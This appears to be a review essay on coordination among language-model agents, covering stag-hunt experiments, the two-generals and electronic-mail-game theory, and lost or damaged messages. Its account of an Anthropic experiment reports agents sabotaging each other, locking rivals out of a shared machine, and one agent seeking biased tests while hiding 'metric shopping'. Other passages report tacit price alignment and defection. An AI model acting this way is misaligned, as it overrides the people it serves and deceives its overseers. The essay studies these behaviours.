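El Mir and colleagues suggest that persistence may be an "alignment tax", meaning that a model that is more cooperative among honest partners loses more when it meets a hostile one. They can't tell whether training to be helpful causes it. Their first-round figures count against the idea, because Mixtral and DeepSeek cooperated as readily as the other two models until somebody betrayed them, and then lost little. The results give no evidence that an agent has to be exploitable to be a good partner.

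GPT-4o was the model whose class changed. It switched for good in all 27 trials in the two groups of four that included it, and in 12 of these it hunted the hare from the first round. It switched in only 5 of 11 trials in groups of five and 5 of 16 in groups of six, which makes it cooperation-persistent there. This is the opposite of the change one would expect, since cooperation requires more trust when there are more players. But the larger groups also had different members, including both Qwen and Llama, and the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from that of membership. Claude Sonnet changed in the same direction, from switching in 17 of 17 trials in a group of four to 8 of 14 in a group of six.

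Two models can also read a simple announcement differently. In one first round, for example, all the players had announced "stag", but some had used a capital letter. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the variation could indicate uncertainty, and chose the hare.

### Messages that some players cannot see

In the second set of conditions, El Mir and colleagues arranged the agents in a ring or a star. In the ring, each agent read the words of its two neighbours but not that of the agent opposite. In the star, one central agent read every word and the other three read only the central agent's. The researchers told the agents about these limits in only some trials. They also ran both versions with every word visible to everyone.

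| Who sees whose word | All four cooperate, agents know the limits | All four cooperate, agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The 5% is five rounds out of 100, so it may come from a single trial that went well from beginning to end.

Missing information can't explain these results on its own, because agents in the ring that didn't know about the hidden word cooperated perfectly. El Mir and colleagues attribute the results to what agents infer about players they can't see. Once a model learns that a player's message is hidden, it starts guessing what that player intends.

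That is plausible, but the two versions of the prompt differed in several other ways. When the researchers concealed the limits, they also removed the number of players, so "If all 4 players hunt the stag" became "If all players hunt the stag". The prompt for choosing an action, as printed, still described the messages as broadcast "by all players". An agent in the ring could therefore conclude that it was in a smaller group whose members had all promised to cooperate. The researchers also removed hidden players from its record of earlier rounds, so it could never see one of them hunt the hare. For agents that knew the limits, the researchers added an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"

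When no messages were hidden, all four agents cooperated in 77% of rounds with the ordinary prompt and in 100% when the prompt left out the number of players. The change in wording therefore raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, with no change in who could see the messages.

The wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop in cooperation. The agents that knew who could see what were told the number of players, and apparently also asked about safety, in all three arrangements, yet joint cooperation was 70% when everyone could see everyone and 5% in the ring. Learning that a message was hidden probably made these models less cooperative, but measuring how much would require a test that describes the limits on visibility without asking whether it is safe to cooperate. The opposite test, hiding a message without telling the agents, is harder to run because an agent that knows there are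 four players can tell when a message is missing.

El Mir and colleagues also combined the star with a liar, in the version where agents knew the limits. Without a liar, agents in this star hunted the stag 24% of the time. With one, the honest agents hunted it 13% of the time when the liar was in the centre and 28% when it was one of the outer players. A liar among the outer players therefore made no clear difference, while one in the centre, whose messages everyone read, made things worse. El Mir and colleagues instead compare the results with the 50% they found with a liar and full visibility, and say that the two problems multiply each other.

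### Was the caution reasonable?

An agent in the ring knows that its two neighbours have promised to cooperate, but it can't read the remaining player's message. If it fully trusts its neighbours, cooperating is the better choice as long as the hidden player cooperates with a probability of at least 0.3. If it trusts each neighbour at 90%, the threshold rises to 0.37. Nothing suggests that the hidden player is less willing to cooperate than the others, and when all players could see each other's messages, the same models hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round. On this evidence alone, the agents were far too cautious.

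The outer players' behavior in the star was easier to justify, because they could read only one promise and had to guess about two other players. Each of those two would have to cooperate with a probability of at least 55%, which is still well below 98%.

The weakness in this reasoning is that the neighbours also have a hidden player to worry about. An agent may be sure that all three of the others are willing to cooperate and still doubt that they will, since each might be put off by the player it can't see. If each has a one-in-three chance of being put off, the probability that all three cooperate is about 0.3.

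The economist Michael Chwe (1996) models this problem in a group of people who will each take part in a collective action only if enough others do. He finds that cliques, in which everyone is in contact with everyone else, create common knowledge that is sufficient for people to act. Suppose four people in a ring can each see only their two neighbours, and each is willing to act if at least three of them will. Each person can count three willing people, including themselves. But if the person opposite were unwilling, the neighbours would count only two and would not act. So nobody can be sure that their neighbours will act. Three people who can all see one another don't have this problem.

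In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), Chwe describes people joining in stages, from initial adopters to late adopters, and finds that a network must create common knowledge within each stage. Players with identical payoffs, as in the stag hunt, plausibly belong to a single stage, so under this theory all four would need to see each other's messages. But an agent that maximises its average payoff needs only a probability of 0.3, not certainty.

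In the ring, Llama hunted the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral only 7% and DeepSeek 8%. Every agent had at least one partner, out of three, that cooperated in fewer than one round in ten, so the fallback action of hunting the hare was the right choice for all of them. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually made that choice, though each was a large part of the reason cooperation failed. Llama and Qwen cooperated too often given what their partners did, and the group averaged 2.4 a round, less than the 3 that each agent would have received if everyone had hunted the hare. One sentence about visibility led models from different developers to opposite choices, which is worse for a mixed group than shared caution.

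Agents are not always this cautious. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. Hunting stag earned each agent 20 points if all ten did it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare earned 12. The agents knew that the stag required all ten and that they could not communicate. In the basic version, they learned only whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many players had chosen hare. For stag to match hare's expected payoff, each of the nine others would have to choose stag with a probability of about 0.94, a far stricter requirement than in the ring. Yet the groups earned 2,082 points on average, with later rounds given less weight. By the same formula, constant success would have earned 2,566 and always choosing hare 1,540.

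Ilami and Heydari call this near-optimal, but it is only about halfway between the two. Still, the hunts can't have collapsed as they did in the ring. Copies of one model may trust each other more easily, and the prompt included a statement that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on the stag, but no question about whether cooperating was safe.

Warning agents about possible liars can make agreement harder even when all of them are honest and have no stake in the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model to settle on one number, with no agent having a stake in which number the group chose. When the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, all-honest groups running on Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs. Without the warning, they did so in 75.4% of runs and in half the time.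 The prompt without the warning, as printed, also assured the agents that everybody was honest, so the gap combines the harm of a warning with the benefit of a reassurance. Real malicious agents lowered the success rate further, mostly by keeping the group from finishing before the deadline and rarely by steering it to a wrong number.

### Why hiding the limits is a poor remedy

El Mir and colleagues warn that telling agents how their network is arranged can itself undermine coordination. An operator might therefore decide not to tell them, and the payoffs of a single round give some support for that. If agents cooperate whenever they don't know about the hidden players, each gets 10 when everyone is honest and 0 when anyone isn't. On average, that beats a guaranteed 3 if the chance of a liar is below 70%. If each agent loses 10 when cooperation fails, instead of getting 0, the threshold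 drops to 35%.

But the agents in the experiment did well because what they didn't know happened to be harmless. Nearly all the players whose messages were hidden were willing to cooperate, and their messages would probably have confirmed it. If one of them had truthfully announced that it would hunt the hare, an agent that knew a message was missing might have held back, while one that didn't know would have hunted the stag and got 0. The researchers never combined a liar with limits that agents didn't know about. In such a game, an agent in the ring could see both neighbours promise to hunt the stag and then do so, and still get 0. Its record would show no broken promise, and it might stop trusting the two neighbours even though they had kept their word.

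Concealment is also hard to maintain among rivals. Each developer can test its agent on the platform and read the documentation, and an agent in a shared workspace can often see who else is there. When cooperation has to be unanimous, one agent that discovers the concealment and becomes wary is enough to make cooperation fail. The user whose agent cooperates alone also bears the loss, and never had the chance to decide whether to accept the risk.

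An operator can instead make sure that announcements reach every agent. The simplest way is to show them to everyone, which raised joint cooperation from 5% to 70% among agents that knew who could see what. If that is impossible, agents can pass on what they have heard. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed 4 to 16 copies of a model in a network and told them that they could exchange messages only with their neighbours. In one task, all the copies had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 99% of cases. The weakest models succeeded in only about two thirds.

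These agents knew about the limits too, but they had time to work around them. Grötschla and colleagues allowed enough rounds for information to cross the network and return, which for a ring of four would be five rounds. In the stag hunt, all the agents sent a single word at the same moment, so none could report what a neighbour had said. The *AgentsNet* task was also easier because it offered no safe alternative to cooperating and no agent was trying to mislead the group. But relaying also lets a liar change other agents' messages before passing them on.

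## Why lost messages can prevent agreement, and when they do not

In the experiments with a ring and a star, some messages were hidden by design and the rest always arrived. On a real network, any message can go missing, and the sender may never find out. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that having the receiver confirm each message can't give two parties certainty. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989, automatic confirmations even prevent an agreement that a single message would have made possible.

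### Two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip. He may get lost or be captured, but on this night he gets through every time.

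The generals still can't agree to attack. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and General B receives it. But A doesn't know that it arrived and won't attack until he does, so B sends a confirmation. The confirmation arrives too, but B doesn't know that it did. Since B knows that A won't attack without it, B needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

No other exchange of messages would work either. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because B would then not know the plan. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals must always attack together, so the receiver has to attack even if the last message is lost. But then one fewer message would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

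Two coding agents that each refuse to switch to the new login component without certainty would be stuck in the same way. Even after a thousand confirmations, the sender of the latest one would not know whether it had arrived.

### What a public announcement adds

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. After A's proposal arrives, B knows about the plan. After B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. After A's next message arrives, B knows that A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires infinitely many of these levels, so no finite number of messages can produce it this way.

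Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show that the higher levels can affect what people do. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves, and they answer at the same time. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. She must therefore be muddy, so the second time she says yes, as does Bob for the same reason.

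Without the father's statement, both children would say no forever. Alice would think her forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but when the father said so in front of them both, each learned that the other knew it too. It wouldn't have helped if he had told each child privately.

Halpern and Moses also describe computers that share one memory and know whatever it contains, so anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A shared chat channel comes close to this, but only if every agent is sure that all the others read the channel before acting. An unread message has the same effect as one that hasn't arrived.

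### The theorem and its assumptions

Halpern and Moses turned the story into a theorem, which Halpern, in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, restates in two parts.

If a plan guarantees that the generals attack only together, then whenever they attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. A general who attacks under such a plan knows that the other is attacking too. He also knows that the other knows he is attacking, and so on without end.

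The other part is that if messages can be delayed without limit, it never becomes common knowledge that any message has arrived. The exact condition is that whenever an agent receives a message, it could instead have received nothing from that moment until any chosen later time, and no other agent would have noticed a difference before that later time.

The proof relies on a chain of possibilities. An agent knows something only if it is true in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation that can be reached from the real one by a series of steps, each leading to a situation that one of the agents can't tell apart from the previous one. Suppose five messages have arrived. The sender of the fifth can't rule out that only four did. If only four had arrived, the sender of the fourth couldn't rule out that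 only three did. After five steps, the chain reaches a situation in which no message has arrived, so "a message has arrived" is not common knowledge in the real situation.

The two parts together imply that the generals never attack, provided that they wouldn't attack without any messages. This assumption excludes the easiest solution, agreeing on a plan beforehand. As Halpern and Moses note, computers can have common knowledge of information put into them before they joined the network. If two developers build in the rule "switch at noon on the first of the month", their agents don't need to exchange any messages. Aircraft use such rules to break ties. But a built-in rule can cover only situations that the developers foresaw, and agents exchange announcements partly to deal with the rest.

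The theorem also assumes that the generals want certainty, so it leaves out payoffs and the probability that a message gets through. Halpern defends this choice on the grounds that networks often lose messages because of congestion, and the probability of congestion is extremely hard to estimate. A designer who can't estimate the risk would like a guarantee, and the theorem shows that none is available. It doesn't imply that the generals would do badly on average if they accepted some risk.

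### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) added the missing payoffs and probabilities. The version here follows *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) but uses the login component as its example. Only agent 1 finds out whether the new component works. The probability q that it works is below one half. Each agent then either stays with the old component or switches to the new one.

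| | Component doesn't work | Component works |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay** | M each | 0 each |
| **Both switch** | 0 each | M each |
| **Only one switches** | −L for the one that switches, 0 for the other | −L for the one that switches, 0 for the other |

L is larger than M, and both are above zero. Staying is the fallback action because it never leads to a loss. If the component works, the agents are in a stag hunt, and an agent should switch only if it thinks the probability that the other will switch is above L/(M + L), which is more than one half because L is larger than M.

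The agents' mail systems send messages automatically. If the component works, agent 1's system sends a notice to agent 2's. Each system replies to every message it receives, and each message goes missing with probability e. The exchange ends when a message is lost, and each agent sees only how many messages its own system sent. When e is 0.01, an average of 99 messages arrive before one goes missing.

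Let M be 1, L be 2 and q be 0.49, the probability used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If we also assume that agent 1 stays when it knows the component doesn't work, the rest of the argument follows step by step.

1. Agent 2 has received nothing. Either the component doesn't work, which has a probability of 0.51, or it works and the message went missing, which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. Agent 2 is therefore 99% sure that the component doesn't work, and it stays.
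2. Agent 1 has sent one message and received no reply. Either its own message went missing, with probability e, or the message arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that its own message went missing is e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), or 0.5025. In that case agent 2 has received nothing and stays. Even if agent 2 would otherwise switch, agent 1 can expect only 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51 from switching, so it stays.
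3. Agent 2 has received one message, replied and heard nothing more. The same calculation gives a 0.5025 chance that its reply went missing, in which case agent 1 stays. Agent 2 therefore stays too.

The argument repeats for every later message, so both agents stay no matter how many messages arrive. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − e) approaches one half as e gets smaller but never falls below it. An agent waiting for a reply always thinks its own message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the reply could be lost only if the message had arrived.

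If e is exactly zero, the component's state is common knowledge, and both agents can switch in equilibrium. Liang points out that whether this sudden change is surprising depends on what one counts as close to common knowledge. Rubinstein considers a long exchange of messages intuitively close to it. But what the agents can know also changes suddenly at zero, since the exchange always breaks off whenever e is above zero. One can take this to mean that a long exchange was never close to common knowledge.

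The result doesn't depend on the details of the mail system. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, the result holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. It may also hold when players choose whether to send a message.

Whether the argument holds depends on the payoffs. In the original login example, switching together earns 7 more than the fallback and switching alone earns 3 less, so M is 7 and L is 3. If agent 2 switches whenever it has received a message, agent 1 can expect to gain 7 × 0.4975 − 3 × 0.5025 = 1.97 from switching in the second step, so the argument fails. In the version where cooperating alone leads to a loss of 10, M is still 7 but L is 13, and the argument holds.

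Whether lost messages prevent agreement also depends on how many steps ahead the agents reason. An agent that has received fifty messages stays only if it follows a chain of reasoning about a hundred steps long and expects its partner to do the same. An agent that thinks two or three steps ahead would probably find fifty messages reassuring enough to switch. Agents from different developers may reason to different depths, in which case one could switch while the other stays.

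### Why one message can be better than many

Now suppose agent 1's system sends a single message when the component works, and nobody replies. Agent 1 plans to switch if the component works, and agent 2 plans to switch if it receives the message. With M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.01, agent 1 expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from switching and 0 from staying. If agent 2 receives the message, it knows that the component works and that agent 1 will switch, so it switches too. If it receives nothing, it stays, for the reason given in the first step. Neither agent can do better by changing its plan, so the two plans are an equilibrium.

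In general, agent 1 should switch if (1 − e)M − eL is above zero, or equivalently if e is below M/(M + L). With these payoffs, switching is worthwhile if the network loses less than a third of messages. This condition is equivalent to the trust threshold, because it requires the chance that the message arrives, 1 − e, to exceed L/(M + L). It is also an equilibrium for both agents to always stay, so a single message makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it.

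The message is equally reliable in both versions of the game, but agent 1 learns something from silence only when replies are automatic. If it expects no reply, it remains 99% sure that its message arrived. If it expects a reply and hears nothing, its confidence falls to just under 50%.

A limit on the number of messages produces results between these two cases. The agent that sends the last permitted message expects no reply, so it can switch with 99% confidence. Any agent that expects a reply and doesn't receive one stays, by the same argument as before. Both agents therefore switch only if every permitted message arrives. The table shows the best equilibrium for the same payoffs and loss rate.

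| Most messages the systems can exchange | Chance that both switch when the component works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 0% |

Adding a second message, a confirmation, also shifts the risk of switching alone from agent 1 to agent 2, because agent 2 switches after sending a reply that agent 1 might not receive.

Confirmations are useful in real systems because a sender that gets no reply can try again, but the mail game doesn't allow this. Agent 1 could get much of the benefit without replies by sending several copies of its announcement. If half of all messages are lost, one copy isn't enough with these payoffs, but two are, because both are lost only a quarter of the time, which is below the limit of a third. This assumes that the losses are independent, but congestion may stop all the copies at once.

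More recipients make it more likely that at least one message is lost. If one agent announces to nine others and all ten must switch, all nine messages arrive 91% of the time when e is 0.01. With M = 1 and L = 2, the announcer should accept the risk for up to 40 recipients.

### Common belief instead of common knowledge

The single message achieves common p-belief, but the long exchange doesn't. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet described this concept in 1989 in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, which replaces certainty with a minimum probability p. As Liang defines it, an agent p-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

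A fact is common p-belief if an event has occurred that everyone p-believes whenever it happens, and that also makes everyone p-believe the fact. Looking for such an event is easier than checking the levels of belief one at a time. In the game with a single message, the message's arrival is such an event. When the message arrives, agent 2 is certain that it has, and agent 1 gives this a probability of 0.99. Both know that the component works, so this fact is common 0.99-belief.

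In the game with automatic replies, no event of this kind gives a p above one half. For example, if exactly ten messages have arrived, the sender of the tenth is still waiting for a reply and assigns a probability of only (1 − e)/(2 − e), or 0.4975, to the event that at least ten have arrived. The same is true for any other number of messages. Even if each agent knows that the component works, and knows that the other knows, through a hundred levels, the fact is never more than common 0.4975-belief.

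The agents can coordinate if this figure meets the trust threshold, L/(M + L). If M is 1 and L is 2, the threshold is 0.67, so the agents can coordinate in the game with one message but not in the game with replies. In the original login example, the threshold is 0.3, so they can coordinate in both games.

The route that messages take also matters. Liang sets an exercise in which two spies write to a central server instead of to each other. Each spy's computer reports to the server when the coast is clear. Once the server has received both reports, it notifies both spies, and each confirms. The server sends its next message only after it receives both confirmations, and the exchange repeats in this way. For the result of the mail game to hold in this setup, L must be more than three times M.

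A spy who has confirmed the server's first message and hears nothing more can still be about 75% sure that the other spy has heard from the server, compared with just under 50% in a direct exchange. Any of four messages may have been lost: the spy's own confirmation, the other spy's confirmation, the server's second message to this spy, or the server's first message to the other spy. When losses are rare, these four are about equally likely, and only the last would leave the other spy uninformed. Agents that announce their plans through a platform could benefit in the same way, as long as the platform keeps running.

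### When every message arrives

Agents can attain common knowledge if every message arrives within a fixed time and they act in step with a shared clock. Halpern describes a procedure that works even if some agents crash, stopping partway through sending their messages and then staying silent. In the first round, every agent tells all the others whether it wants to attack. In each later round, every agent passes on everything it has heard. If at most t agents can crash, all the working agents have the same reports after t + 1 rounds and can make the same decision. A report that an agent first hears in the last round must have passed through t + 1 different agents, and at least one of them didn't crash and so sent the report to everyone.

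With four agents of which one might crash, this takes two rounds. The agents need both rounds even if nothing goes wrong, because after the first, an agent can't rule out that another crashed before telling a third. If faulty agents may also lie, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. If there is no shared clock and no limit on how slow an agent can be, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement, even if only one agent might crash, because the others can't tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow. These results concern agreement among the agents that still work, so if a stag hunt needs every agent and one fails, agreement can at most help the rest fall back together.

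Small uncertainties about timing are enough to rule out common knowledge in the usual sense. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) give the example of a message that is certain to arrive in either one or two seconds, but whose receiver doesn't know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender is sure that the receiver has it. But if the receiver got it only just then, the receiver may think it was sent one second ago, and so can't yet be sure that the sender is sure. That takes another second, and so does each further level of knowledge about what the other knows. By this standard, nothing said in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the delays on the line vary slightly.

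Gonczarowski and Moses conclude that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict because it requires everyone to reach it at the same instant. They propose a definition based on what each agent knows at its own moment. When the sender sends a message, it knows that the receiver will know, on receiving it, that the sender knew this when sending it, and so on. Under this definition, a letter that takes seven or eight hours by carrier pigeon creates common knowledge between sender and receiver if pigeons always arrive.

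The generals can coordinate an attack if delivery is certain. Suppose they want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger who is certain to arrive within two hours. The first general can start preparing after sending the message, and the second after receiving it, without either needing a confirmation.

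Gonczarowski and Moses show that the same idea applies to games that look quite different. In each of their examples, agent 1 learns whether an attack can succeed and can act no later than period 49, while agent 2 can act until period 99.

- If agent 1's messages take 50 or 51 periods, agent 1 sends word at the start and attacks by its deadline. At that point agent 2 has heard nothing, but it is certain to hear in time.
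- If agent 1's messages may take anywhere from 1 to 100 periods and replies take two or three, agent 1 waits for a confirmation. Agent 2 attacks only if the message came early enough for its confirmation to reach agent 1 by period 49.
- If agent 2 may not be active at all, it announces "I'm alive!" as soon as it starts, while agent 1 reports whether the attack can succeed. Each attacks only after receiving the other's message and only if the attack can succeed.

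In the second example, a confirmation helps because it is certain to arrive once agent 2 has decided to rely on it. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that when a failed attack is infinitely costly, the best equilibrium in all such games is for each agent to act as soon as it knows, through their kind of common knowledge, that the other will act in time. Attacks never fail in this equilibrium. For finite losses, they say a similar result holds with common p-belief.

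Agents often don't need to act simultaneously, and the allowed delay may differ from one agent to the next. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) gives the example of a robotic car wash. One robot washes the left side of a car in four minutes, and another washes the right side in six. Drying can start only when both sides are done, but it must start within five minutes of the first side being finished to avoid stains. The left robot may therefore start up to three minutes before the right one or up to seven minutes after it. Each robot can begin once it knows that the other will act within these limits.

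Developers can make use of such limits. For example, each half of the program could accept both the old and the new login component for an hour. The first agent to switch would then do no damage, provided that its message was certain to reach the other agent and that the other agent was certain to switch within the hour. Without that certainty, the hour only postpones the problem. Gonczarowski and Moses say that their definition doesn't help in the mail game, where any message may be lost. Agents on such a network have to accept some risk, and how much depends on how often their messages fail.

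## Missing, late, damaged and unread messages among language-model agents

In the mail game, messages fail only by disappearing before they arrive. Communication among language-model agents can also fail because an agent doesn't know the others exist and so never writes to them, or because a message arrives too late, loses part of its content, or is still unread when the recipient acts. Several experiments from 2026 deal with these failures, but their main results all come from groups whose agents apparently ran on a single model. Whether groups that mix models would cope better or worse is still unknown.

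### Missing: three agents with conflicting instructions

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model were each instructed to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no copy knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

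Only one of the three agents could finish its task, provided the other two stood aside. If none stood aside, the agents kept undoing each other's work. This resembles a three-player game of chicken. The safe outcome was for all three to stop and ask a person which language to use.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own with increasingly aggressive measures, such as disguising programs and locking rivals out of the shared machine. A short note from each agent naming the language its user had asked for would have explained why their work kept disappearing.

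Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. Episodes in the fourth group never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

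The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent first won by force, locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and joined a truce. Anthropic says that models of this class often lock the others out before they resolve a conflict productively, and that more capable models can use force more quickly.

In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents wrote to each other in text files and in notes attached to code changes. They explained that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". A truce requires all three agents to agree, so every truce involved communication of some kind, and the counts don't measure how much it helped. Measuring that would require comparing these episodes with ones in which the agents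 could announce their plans from the start.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents announced a conditional strategy. They proposed to test how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep the code, so each was in effect promising to withdraw if another version won. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Torges predicted this dispute over rules, but here it did not stop the agents, and the losers handed over the code. However, the losers were copies of the winner, and by conceding they abandoned what their own users had asked for. An agent from a rival developer might hold out for longer.

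Other experiments compare agents with and without a way to send messages. In one environment that Paliskara and colleagues built, 4 to 16 agents share an overnight budget for running jobs, and each user tells only their own agent how important their jobs are. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 7% of the best possible value without direct messages and 30% with them. Teams using Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 2% and 12%. A single agent that served everyone achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

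The same researchers also simulated a clinic where each patient's agent tries to get an appointment in a full calendar. For four of the five models, teams without direct messages did as well as teams with them, or better. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. All the agents could read and write shared patient notes, so they could exchange information without direct messages. Agents can also use a public record to coordinate in harmful ways. Anthropic found that agents without a private channel still kept their prices aligned.

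Agents that have no way to coordinate can also overwhelm a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### Late: when punishment takes time

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma that ran continuously for 60 seconds. Every second, each agent chose to cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 while both cooperated and 1 while both defected, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. A change of action took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a fixed delay. The prompt described the delay and gave each agent the sole objective of maximising its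 own reward.

The agents had rival aims but could not announce anything. Each learned about the other only from its actions, so the experiment tests what happens when an agent is slow to discover and punish a defection. Both agents in a pair apparently ran on the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

With both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The share of time in which both agents defected hardly changed. When mutual cooperation fell, it was mostly replaced by exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated.

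The payoffs explain the fall. If agent 1 defects and agent 2 retaliates as soon as it sees this, the retaliation takes effect only after the delay, and until then agent 1 earns 5 points a second instead of 3. With a 5-second delay, agent 1 gains about 10 extra points, compared with at most 2 if agent 2 can retaliate a second later. One agent in the 5-second version mistook its partner's slow response for forgiveness, even though its prompt had described the delay. It noted that its partner had not retaliated, concluded that this "indicates patience", and defected.

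The same arithmetic gives a gain of about 40 points at 20 seconds, so it can't explain the recovery. Nishimoto and colleagues point instead to how the agents reacted to each other. They mostly played something close to tit for tat, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so one defection can set off a long series of reprisals. A 60-second game has time for twelve replies when each takes 5 seconds, but only three when each takes 20. The researchers had also given the agents an agreeable personality, and agreeable agents tended to resume cooperating soon after defecting. Long delays therefore made defection more tempting but left time for fewer reprisals.

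A simple simulation without language models produced a similar curve. In it, an agent follows tit for tat with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. With the settings the researchers used, this second probability reaches 1 at a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, so the temptation to defect stops growing before the recovery begins, whereas in the actual game it keeps growing. The simulation shows that slower reprisals could produce the recovery, but not that they did so among the language models.

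Some of the recovery may come from the experiment's design. Each agent saw a record of only the last 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, the start of a defection had dropped out of the record by the time retaliation appeared, so an agent could easily miss the connection. The researchers also measured cooperation only in the final 20 seconds, and with a 20-second delay, no decision made in those seconds could take effect before the game ended.

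The samples were small, at ten games for each model at each delay. One pair that spent the final 20 seconds cooperating instead of exploiting would raise the average by 10 percentage points. All these games used the same personality, and both agents had the same delay. Agents from rival developers would often have unequal delays, because one model may respond more slowly or run on a more distant server. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest moving the server so that agents have equal delays, or adjusting the agents' speaking time to compensate, but did not test either idea.

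Delay creates no such temptation in the login example. An agent that abandons joint cooperation there is immediately worse off, however long its partner takes to respond. The partner loses more, because it keeps cooperating alone for a payoff of 0 until it learns of the change. A prompt warning before falling back would prevent the partner's loss at no loss to the sender.

### Damaged: messages that still look complete

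An agent can notice when an expected message doesn't arrive, but a message that has lost part of its content may look normal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks from five fields. The agents in each team had different roles but worked on the same task, so they had no rival aims. Their messages carried requests and evidence, and the study did not test announcements of strategies. The researchers compared three model configurations, apparently without combining them in one team.

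A program intercepted selected messages before the recipient used them and, depending on the test, dropped, delayed, repeated, reordered or altered them. Each message was an agent's request for an action, an observation returned by a tool, or evidence that one agent passed to another that had to check it or make a decision. In total, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed.

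For 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, there are complete records of whether anyone detected the problem. There was no immediate sign of a problem in 20.7% of these, and in 76.2% of failures that began with partial content. In the paper's opening example, a message reaches a verifying agent without some of the evidence it should contain. The format is still valid, so the verifier accepts the message and the work continues.

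Losing a few words could easily change the meaning of an announcement. Suppose a coding agent writes "I will switch to the new component if you confirm by noon", and only the first seven words arrive. The recipient sees an unconditional promise and no reason to confirm. It switches and gets 0, because the sender has received no confirmation and keeps the old component. If the whole message had been lost, the recipient could have taken the fallback action and got 3.

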